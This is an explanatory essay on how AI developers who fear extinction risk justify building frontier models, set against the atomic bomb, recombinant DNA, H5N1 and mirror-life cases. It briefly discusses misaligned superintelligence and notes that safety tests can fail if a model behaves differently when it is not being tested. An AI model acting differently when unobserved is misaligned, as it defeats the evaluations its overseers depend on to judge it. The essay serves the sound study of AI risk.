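# How developers who believe their technology could cause catastrophe should reason and act

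## What do AI developers say they believe, and why is it a problem?

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of their time, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI. Many people who run or work for these companies think their technology could cause a catastrophe: human extinction, a permanent loss of human control, or millions of deaths. Yet they continue to build it. Whether someone with that belief can justify doing so depends on ethics, on strategy among rivals, and on how well people judge the danger of a technology when their income and life's work depend on it. Nuclear physicists and biologists have faced versions of the same question.

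In September 2026 two Anthropic researchers were unusually blunt about the danger they see in AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and personally estimated the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, as Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger, who was replying to a researcher named Jacob Coxon who had just resigned from Anthropic in protest, added that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Samuel Marks, who leads one of Anthropic's oversight teams, then published his own thread, also in a personal capacity. Marks wrote that developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something about as bad, possibly within a few years, and that "the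 more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

Both were worried mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do an increasing share of the work of building their successors. Hubinger rates the risk from current models as low, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap*, but thinks recursive self-improvement is coming faster than Anthropic's researchers had expected.

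Alignment, the problem that Hubinger's team works on, means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. It is hard because nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes a model as roughly the result of repeating one simple optimisation step many times on a vast amount of computing power, and says nobody can fully describe how the result works. Training can reward good conduct in the situations the trainers thought to include, but the model may generalise badly to situations they did not foresee, and more capable models meet more of those. Marks says developers can nudge a model towards better behaviour but cannot robustly align it. Insofar as they have a plan, it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training that they can align their successors better than humans can.

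People in the field distinguish capability work, which makes models more powerful, from safety work, which makes them less dangerous. Coxon did capability work on the large first stage of training, and Marks does safety work. But some work does both. Pachocki gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It advanced alignment and was also key to making the first AI assistants.

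### Leaders, surveys and doubters

Hubinger and Marks's views match what the heads of the companies have said for years. Bove's *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both...* (2023) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the bad outcome as "lights-out for all of us". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Altman calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and Musk calling AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". In 2023, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, agreeing that reducing that risk should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and ...". In July 2026, Hassabis called for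 "urgent action", according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*. Three days before Hubinger's post became news, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer.

The worry is common among AI researchers at large, but their typical estimate is lower. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 replied (15% of those it reached), according to its *FAQ* on the method. It asked a random subset of them how likely they thought future progress in AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean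 of 16.2%, which was raised by a minority who gave very high figures. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but Kauk, writing in November 2026, still used the 2023 answers as the human benchmark. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents and also produced a median of 5%, or 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026).

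The 5% median is probably not the result of worried people being more likely to reply. AI Impacts says that its invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median. But this also means that many of the 5% answers came from people who had barely considered the matter. Some researchers object to the questions themselves. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey invites speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism. AI Impacts itself calls the answers rough estimates.

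A newer survey covers a somewhat smaller disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the people alive within five years. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked its members between 19 May and 10 June 2026 how likely this is. LEAP's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the members as AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and proven forecasters. In LEAP's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 1% chance by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. Those figures rise to 5% and 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

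Some well-informed people put the risk near zero. The best known is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta for years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compiles individual estimates from secondary sources. The estimates range from under 0.01% for LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds some high estimates from people who have worked at frontier developers, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collects estimates from several prominent people.

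| Who | Outcome | By when | Chance | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction, if there is no regulation or joint slowdown | Three years | 70% | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | Not stated | About 50% | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
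| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% | Axios |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Catastrophe from AI | Not stated | Up to 20% | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | Extinction | Not stated | 10–20% | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | Ten years | Above 10% | Axios |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | More than 10% of people die | 2100 | 10% (median) | LEAP |
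| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Not stated | 5% (median) | Kauk |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | More than 10% of people die | 2100 | 2% (median) | LEAP |
| Yann LeCun | "Doom", undefined | Not stated | Under 0.01% | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |

These figures answer different questions. Hubinger's 10% is the probability that AI kills everyone within ten years, while the LEAP experts' 10% is the probability that it kills at least a tenth of humanity by the end of the century if progress is rapid. For 2050, the same experts say 5%. Hubinger is therefore far more pessimistic than the median expert, even on the assumption of fast progress. The numbers are also rough estimates. Axios notes that inside a lab, a 10% "p(doom)" (slang for the probability of disaster) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. But uncertainty about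 extinction is not reassuring, and a developer who uses the number that way still has to decide what to do.

### The apparent inconsistency

It is hard to reconcile believing that a technology could kill everyone with choosing to help build it. The computer scientist Cal Newport found the replies from Hubinger and Marks more shocking than Coxon's resignation, and he described them as a threat in his title, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing does not yet know how to make it safe.

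The two statements conflict only given the principle that nobody should help build something that has a real chance of killing everyone. Most people would accept that principle without argument. Anyone trying to make sense of the developers' position therefore has to doubt that they believe what they say, find a reason the principle fails in this case, or conclude that they are acting wrongly.

Many people doubt that the developers are sincere. Critics say the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that protects incumbents. Anthropic was preparing a share offering at a value of up to $2 trillion when Hubinger wrote. TNW's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* contrasts Anthropic's warnings with its conduct, including its decision in February 2026 to abandon a unilateral commitment in its safety policy. But Axios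 reports that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly frightened in conversations over several months. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian parliamentarians that the fear of extinction is decades old and predates both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the transcript at openparliament.ca, though he allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

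The evidence suggests that the researchers, at least, are sincere. Admitting that "we do not yet have a plan" would be a strange way to advertise, and the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey, a far wider group than the staff of a few companies, typically gave lower estimates that were still well above zero. Companies' conduct is harder to interpret, because a company that drops a safety commitment may not believe its own warnings, or it may believe them and fear its rivals more.

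A developer who sincerely believes AI could cause catastrophe might still say that its benefits outweigh the risk. The usual way to compare them is by expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) calculates that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation, since there are more than eight billion people. By the same arithmetic, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to more than 800 million expected deaths. Anyone who thinks the benefits are larger has to identify benefits great enough to outweigh those deaths. Pachocki mentions new therapies, faster science and broad material abundance.

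Two other defences concern the difference a developer makes. The first, the replaceability argument, is that someone else would build the technology anyway and do it worse. The second is that a developer can lower the risk, for instance by doing safety research on the most advanced models. Pachocki's strongest reason for training much smarter models quickly is that the world will need them to defend against dangerous AI built by others. Marks attributes the companies' persistence to commercial incentives and the belief that they are racing against less responsible developers. Only the belief about rivals could justify continuing.

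Both defences depend on the counterfactual effect of an action, which is the difference between what happens if you act and what would have happened if you had not. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of extinction is 10% with a careful company in the race and would be 12% without it. The company then lowers the risk by two percentage points, even though it is building the dangerous technology itself. But if its presence spurs its rivals on, and the chance would be 8% without it, the company raises the risk by two points. The chance of extinction is 10% in both cases, so Hubinger's estimate alone is not enough to determine whether Anthropic does more good than harm.

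Perhaps none of these defences works and the builder is simply acting wrongly. Coxon says that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is behaving responsibly. On this view, the builder's sincerity is no excuse and probably makes things worse, because the builder knows the danger.

### The company's choice and the employee's

A company that fears catastrophe can refuse to build frontier models, or stop building them. It can build them carefully, requiring each model to pass safety tests before work continues. It can slow down on its own, or make a conditional commitment to slow or stop if, for example, a rival does the same. It can also warn governments and the public. Companies combine these options. According to Pachocki, OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, says it will hold back further scaling "as needed", and hopes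 that voluntary slowdowns become commonplace.

An employee has less power and different options. They can refuse certain projects, move from capability work to safety work, argue for a slower pace from inside, warn the public, or leave. Leaving may also change less than a company's withdrawal, which stops a whole research programme or passes it to someone else. The company may fill an engineer's post within weeks, unless the engineer had rare skills or the departure changes other people's minds.

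Whether a company is acting rightly does not settle what each person in it should do. Marks stays at Anthropic in the hope that safety research there will make extinction less likely, and has also signed an open letter from AI company staff in favour of slowing down. That hope could be a good reason to stay even if Anthropic is wrong to train frontier models. A colleague whose job is to make those models more powerful would need a different reason.

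## What did earlier scientists do when they feared their own work?

Physicists who feared a German atomic bomb set out to build one first, and nearly all of them carried on after that fear had gone. Biologists paused some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 and some bird flu experiments in 2012, and later resumed them. Since 2024, some of the scientists who had hoped to make "mirror" bacteria have urged everyone not to. Researchers stopped most readily when they had little to lose by stopping and could get most of the benefits another way.

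### The atomic bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard helped start the American atomic bomb project and later tried to stop the government from using the bomb. According to the teaching guide *The Atomic Bomb*, Szilard wrote most of the 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that told President Roosevelt such a bomb was possible and that Germany might be working on one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, joined the project for a similar reason. In a passage that Miller (2005) quotes in *Leaving the Manhatten Project*, Rotblat recalls deciding that only the threat of retaliation could stop Germany from using a bomb, and he never imagined that the Allies would use theirs.

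Two things Rotblat learned in 1944 undermined this reasoning. In a 1985 article excerpted in *Rotblat Account*, he recalls hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner in March that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. By the end of the year it was clear to him that the Germans had given up their own project. He asked to leave the Los Alamos laboratory and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

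Before Rotblat left Los Alamos, the intelligence chief there produced a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat could refute it from the dates it contained, but the chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so his departure could not persuade anyone else.

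The scientists who stayed most often told Rotblat that they did so out of scientific curiosity. They wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to oppose any further use once peace came. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat says that these three groups were a minority with a social conscience, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how their work would be used.

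Rotblat's account is one man's recollection after forty years, and it explains why other people did not do what he did. But he does not claim to be better than they were, and writes that he cannot guarantee he would not behave the same way again. His account also shows that anyone who put off the debate until after the test had only three weeks for it, since the test took place on 16 July 1945 and the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

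Some scientists objected before then. Physicists on the project had already calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but a committee at its Chicago laboratory was more worried about an arms race. In June 1945, the committee's *Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not keep its lead for more than a few years, because other countries knew the basic physics and could find uranium. It also argued that dropping the bomb on Japan without warning would destroy the trust needed for any agreement to control such weapons. It proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of all the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

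The committee also argued that if agreement was hopeless and a race inevitable, the country in front should delay the race for as long as possible, and that revealing the bomb would start it at once. It thought rivals might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The government's scientific advisers had rejected the committee's proposal because they believed no technical demonstration would convince Japan to surrender, according to *The Manhattan Project*.

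Szilard tried again on 17 July with *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), which 69 colleagues also signed. They accepted that atomic attacks might be effective but asked the president not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. In a cover letter to an earlier draft, Szilard wrote that many people condemned Germans for their silence under the Nazis, and that the project's scientists would have far less excuse for staying silent. Officials later listed the signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and in many cases noted when their employment ended. Gene Dannen, who published the text, infers that officials used the lists for retaliation.

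By the time of the petition, the bombs belonged to the Army and the scientists could only advise. They had more power in 1939, when the government needed them to tell it that a bomb was possible.

### Norbert Wiener's refusal

When a researcher at an aircraft company asked Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for a copy of a wartime paper relevant to guided missiles, Wiener refused in an open letter, *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). He argued that such missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and that the scientists who built the atomic bomb had given unlimited power to the people they least trusted to use it. He did not expect to publish any more work that "irresponsible militarists" could use to do harm.

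Wiener conceded that the researcher could get the paper from the government, so his protest was only "pro forma". It probably had almost no effect on missile research. But he wanted other scientists to see the letter and make up their own minds, and he was well known enough to be heard. His withdrawal from a military-funded conference that January made national news, according to Strand's *The 'Rebellious Scientist' Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut*. Rotblat, by contrast, deprived the bomb project of a physicist when he left but could not explain his decision.

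### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

Molecular biologists acted much earlier in the life of their technology, recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack heard that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was planning an experiment with SV40, a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells. *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022) recounts that Pollack feared the virus's DNA might cause cancer in people if it got into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg agreed to hold off on the experiment.

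The technique spread anyway. By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had given *E. coli* an antibiotic-resistance gene, and worried colleagues asked the US National Academy of Sciences to act. The academy formed a committee headed by Berg and so, in the words of Time's *Doomsday*, "bounced the problem right back to the molecular biologists". Berg was shocked to find other scientists planning the kind of tumour virus experiment he had given up.

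In July 1974 the committee, which now included Boyer and Cohen, published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*). One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The committee admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause might end some worthwhile research. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause.

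The committee had also asked for an international meeting early the next year to decide what should follow. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, along with some lawyers and 16 journalists. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment. The lowest required little more than lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench, while the highest required air locks and showers. A few experiments were still off limits, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

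The most useful idea at Asilomar was probably biological containment, which meant doing the same experiments in bacteria weakened so that they could hardly survive outside a laboratory. Participants thought this could make the work safer "by many orders of magnitude". In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the recommendations into guidelines. For some experiments it required strains so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside. The NIH paid for most recombinant DNA research and could withhold money from anyone who ignored the rules. Within a few years, according to the National Library of Medicine, experience showed that the dangers were minimal.

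At Asilomar, which is often held up as a model, the people who wanted to do the experiments also wrote the rules. Berg led both the committee that called for the pause and the one that organised the conference. Nearly everyone with a say was a scientist, and the laboratories' neighbours, who would also have been exposed to an escaped organism, had no vote. The agenda covered how to contain biological hazards but not whether society wanted the technology.

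Defenders can reply that in 1974 hardly anyone besides the scientists understood the danger. The scientists raised the alarm themselves, gave up experiments they wanted to do, let reporters watch the debate, and passed the rules to a public agency that could enforce them. I wouldn't dismiss that last step, because it made following the rules a condition of funding rather than just a promise among colleagues.

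But the NIH also existed to promote research, so it was hardly neutral. Because the danger turned out to be small, nobody learned whether scientists regulating themselves would abandon a field that proved too dangerous.

### Bird flu

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the deadly H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Critics feared that an accident, or someone copying the work, could start a pandemic. In December the US government asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012).

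A month later Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on work that would make H5N1 spread more easily in mammals, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012). CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* reports that Michael Osterholm, a member of the government's biosecurity advisory board, welcomed the pause but thought it "overambitious" to expect an international plan in 60 days. The pause lasted a year, and both disputed papers came out during it. It therefore delayed new experiments but did not contain the knowledge that had caused the alarm.

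The researchers also decided when to end the pause. By October 2012 Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka were arguing in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that some countries had suitable safety conditions and that the work was essential to pandemic preparation. In January 2013 forty scientists declared the pause over for countries with clear rules. The United States, the largest funder of flu research, was not yet one of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume*. In WFDD's *Scientists Put An End To Moratorium On Bird Flu Research*, Fouchier said American officials might need another one, two or three years, and asked, "So, how long do you want us to wait?" His complaint was fair, but nobody had agreed at the outset what would have to happen before work resumed, or who would judge whether it had happened.

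The next pause came from the US government, which in October 2014 stopped releasing new money for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible, according to HHS's *Deliberative Process and Funding Pause on Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research*. (Gain-of-function research gives an organism new properties.) The government could only ask researchers whose work was already under way or privately funded to stop, Newsday reported. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review.

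American policy has since become much stricter. In 2026 the White House barred federal funding for seven kinds of dangerous gain-of-function research on any pathogen, according to Huxiu's Chinese-language report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter rules, says the policy could prove too lax or too strict because much about how it will work is uncertain. About half of the 40 projects that the government had suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Congress would still have to act to control privately funded research.

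### Mirror life

All known organisms build their proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and their DNA from "right-handed" building blocks. Both would be reversed in a mirror bacterium. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they might largely miss a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that they could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

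Several of the 38 authors had wanted to make mirror organisms. Some had shared a $3 million grant from the US National Science Foundation in 2019 to design and build mirror cells, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Kate Adamala, the paper's first author, had worked towards building them. Most of the authors doubted the danger at first but changed their minds after analysing it, without waiting for an accident.

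Adamala and colleagues rejected the Asilomar solution of weakened bacteria. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient not found in nature, but they argue that someone else could remove that safeguard fairly easily once the organism existed. They therefore recommend that nobody make one, that funders refuse to pay for attempts, and that governments consider monitoring purchases of some ingredients. They would still allow research on individual mirror molecules, which may work as long-lasting drugs and which chemists can produce without a living mirror cell. The group gave up the goal of creating mirror bacteria, but most of the practical benefits they foresaw are still available.

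By 2026 there was wide agreement about the danger but no settled way to enforce restraint. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass, one of the authors, as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" it is, but adds that prevention is proving difficult. The new American policy bars federal money for mirror life research. Huxiu reports that no government has passed a law against it and that scientists disagree about a ban. Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) write in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that it could be ten to thirty years away. Those who have promised not to build it could not yet do so anyway, so their restraint so far is only weak evidence that it will last.

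### How frontier AI compares

| Case | Who had to agree | Money at stake | Wartime pressure | Checking compliance | Safer route to the benefits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic bomb | Rival governments | Vast public spending | Intense | Hard, though uranium could be tracked | None agreed |
| Recombinant DNA | A small research field | Mostly grants at first | None | Mostly trust, then funding rules | Weakened bacteria |
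| H5N1 | A few dozen researchers and their funders | Mostly grants | None | Mostly trust and funding rules | Disputed |
| Mirror life | Few laboratories so far | Small so far | None | Easier while ingredients are rare | Mirror molecules made chemically |
| Frontier AI | Several companies and rival governments | Up to $2 trillion for Anthropic alone | No general war, but a perceived race | Computing power is easier to track than its use | Disputed |

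On most of these counts, frontier AI looks more like the atomic bomb than like recombinant DNA research. The biologists who paused in 1974 were giving up experiments with a technique that had no practical use yet. The big money came later, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech only in 1976. AI companies would be pausing with investors already committed and rivals close behind. They also don't depend on one public funder. The NIH could enforce the Asilomar rules by withholding grants, but a government that wanted similar power over AI companies would probably need new laws.

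An AI company can require stronger precautions for more capable models, much as the Asilomar scientists did for riskier organisms, but this graded containment is harder to put into practice for AI. Biologists could measure how many weakened bacteria survived outside the laboratory, while AI developers have no comparable measure of whether a model will behave well in situations they did not foresee.

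Computing power might be a better parallel. Franck and colleagues suggested rationing uranium ore as perhaps the simplest way to control nuclear weapons, because making explosives required processing large amounts of it. Training a frontier model similarly requires enormous numbers of specialised chips, which are also hard to hide. But these chips have many more harmless uses than enriched uranium, so an inspector could not tell what a company was training just by counting them.

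The bomb project also shows a danger in building something because a rival might. Pachocki's argument that the world will need very capable models to defend against other people's dangerous AI resembles Rotblat's reason for joining the project. Rotblat's reason depended on the possibility of a German bomb, and he left when he thought that possibility had gone. Yet Franck and colleagues say they lived in "constant apprehension" about German progress until the last day of the war in Europe, more than four months after he left. Scientists on the same project disagreed about the German threat. An AI developer who is building because of less careful competitors could say now what evidence about them would be enough to make it stop. Otherwise it may keep building after its reason no longer holds, as many of Rotblat's colleagues did.

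AI researchers have an advantage over Rotblat because they can usually explain publicly why they are leaving. Coxon did so on resigning from Anthropic, and Hubinger replied in public.

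## How should a developer weigh a chance of catastrophe against the benefits?

Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction is a degree of belief. It cannot be based on past cases, as an insurer's estimate of the chance of a house fire is, because no past case exists of a species building superintelligent AI. Someone who believes the chance is 10% should find extinction about as likely as drawing a black ball from an urn of 10 black balls and 90 white ones.

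Subjective probabilities can be more or less accurate. When a good forecaster gives many events a 10% chance, about one in ten happens. Extinction forecasts can't be checked this way, because extinction happens at most once and nobody would survive to check. A developer can look at how well the same people have forecast smaller things, such as when a model would reach some ability, but that is weak evidence of how well they forecast extinction.

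People make other serious decisions using rough, disputed probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after Roger Boisjoly and other engineers had warned against launching it. As with AI, those engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on. Risk managers often have to get such probabilities from experts' judgement, and they cannot avoid doing so when doing nothing is one of the options.

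Two people can both estimate a 10% chance of catastrophe but differ in how certain they are. One may be fairly sure that the risk is close to 10%, while the other thinks it equally likely to be 1% or 19%. Both should use 10% in an expected-value calculation, but the second person has much more to gain from research that would show which figure is right.

Experts' estimates differ widely, partly because a forecast of catastrophe combines several judgements. Suppose that catastrophe requires developers to build superintelligence soon, the system to end up misaligned, and people to fail to stop it. To use invented figures, an expert who gives these steps probabilities of 80%, 50% and 50% arrives at a risk of 20%, while another who gives them 40%, 20% and 10% arrives at 0.8%. Their estimates for each step differ by at most a factor of five, but their totals differ by a factor of 25. No experiment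 has settled how likely any of the steps is.

Experts also make different assumptions about how people will behave. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what a model is doing, and whether they will hold it back if something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the idea that building AI means rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. On this view, a developer's estimate of the risk includes a forecast of its own conduct. Suppose a developer thinks the risk is 4% if the industry is careful and 16% if it isn't, and considers both equally likely. Its estimate is 10%, but it should not treat that figure as fixed to the extent that it can influence how careful the industry is.

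### The bomb and the atmosphere

The physicists of the atomic bomb project faced a possible extinction that they could calculate. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that Edward Teller raised the fear at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942 that a fission bomb could set off a fusion chain reaction in the air. The bomb might heat the atmosphere so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse with one another. The paper says the scientists also considered fusion between nitrogen and the hydrogen in water vapour.

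Robert Oppenheimer told Arthur Compton, who ran the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, that he feared a nuclear weapon could set the planet on fire. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* tells the story from Compton's later account. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton as saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis "than to run the chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind".

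The calculation compares how fast the air gains and loses energy, because the reaction can spread only if the gain is faster. Fusing nuclei release energy, which heats the air around them and can make more nuclei fuse. But hot electrons radiate energy away, and air is so transparent that the radiation escapes. A 1946 report by three of the project's scientists, which Inside Science quotes, concluded that the losses always exceed the gains. Where the three lacked measurements, they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger, for instance about how readily nitrogen nuclei react. Even so, their report, which came after the bombs had exploded in New Mexico and Japan, recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

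Most of their colleagues had stopped worrying well before that. Shortly before the first test, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Taken literally, Compton's standard would have ruled out the test, since no calculation can show that the chance of an untried disaster is exactly zero, so the physicists had to decide when an argument for safety was good enough.

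Manhattan Project physicists could describe exactly how a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They assumed the worst wherever they lacked knowledge and showed that the atmosphere still would not burn. No AI developer has a comparable argument, because nobody knows what a developer would have to calculate to show that a superintelligent system will not turn against people.

Even good physicists sometimes get such calculations wrong. In 1954, designers at Los Alamos expected Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, to yield between 4 and 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that the designers' model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation, according to *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026).

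### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord and colleagues show how to allow for mistakes like this one. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument for safety is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety report can provide only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The second half of the formula covers the possibility that the report is mistaken.

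Suppose a report puts the risk of an experiment at 1 in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be 1 in 100. The first half of the formula gives about 1 in a million. The second half gives 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, 10 of which come from the chance that the argument is flawed. In the paper's example, a reported risk of 1 in a billion becomes just over 1 in a million.

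A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also examine the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York, which some people feared could turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter. An influential analysis put that risk below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%. Five years after the collider started running, two researchers found a gap in the argument. It relied on the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had not survived.

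The same problem makes extremely small probability estimates almost meaningless. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 1 in 10^40. The chance that some part of the physics behind that estimate is wrong must be vastly larger.

A second, independent argument for safety helps a great deal. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But two safety tests of an AI model could fail together if both assume the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

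Ord and colleagues point out that the correction hardly matters for someone who already puts the risk at 10%. It matters much more for people who are very confident either way. If there is a 10% chance that LeCun's reasoning is flawed, and the risk in that case is 5%, the median in the 2023 survey, then the combined risk is about 0.5%, or about fifty times his upper limit of 0.01%. On the same assumptions, Yampolskiy's 99.9% falls to about 90%. A developer should be especially careful in judging how likely its own safety argument is to be flawed, because it wants that probability to be low and is therefore prone to motivated reasoning.

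### What a year's delay costs

Deaths from ordinary causes give developers a strong reason to hurry. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) emphasises that about 170,000 people die every day. That is roughly 60 million a year, or about 0.7% of the world's 8.2 billion people.

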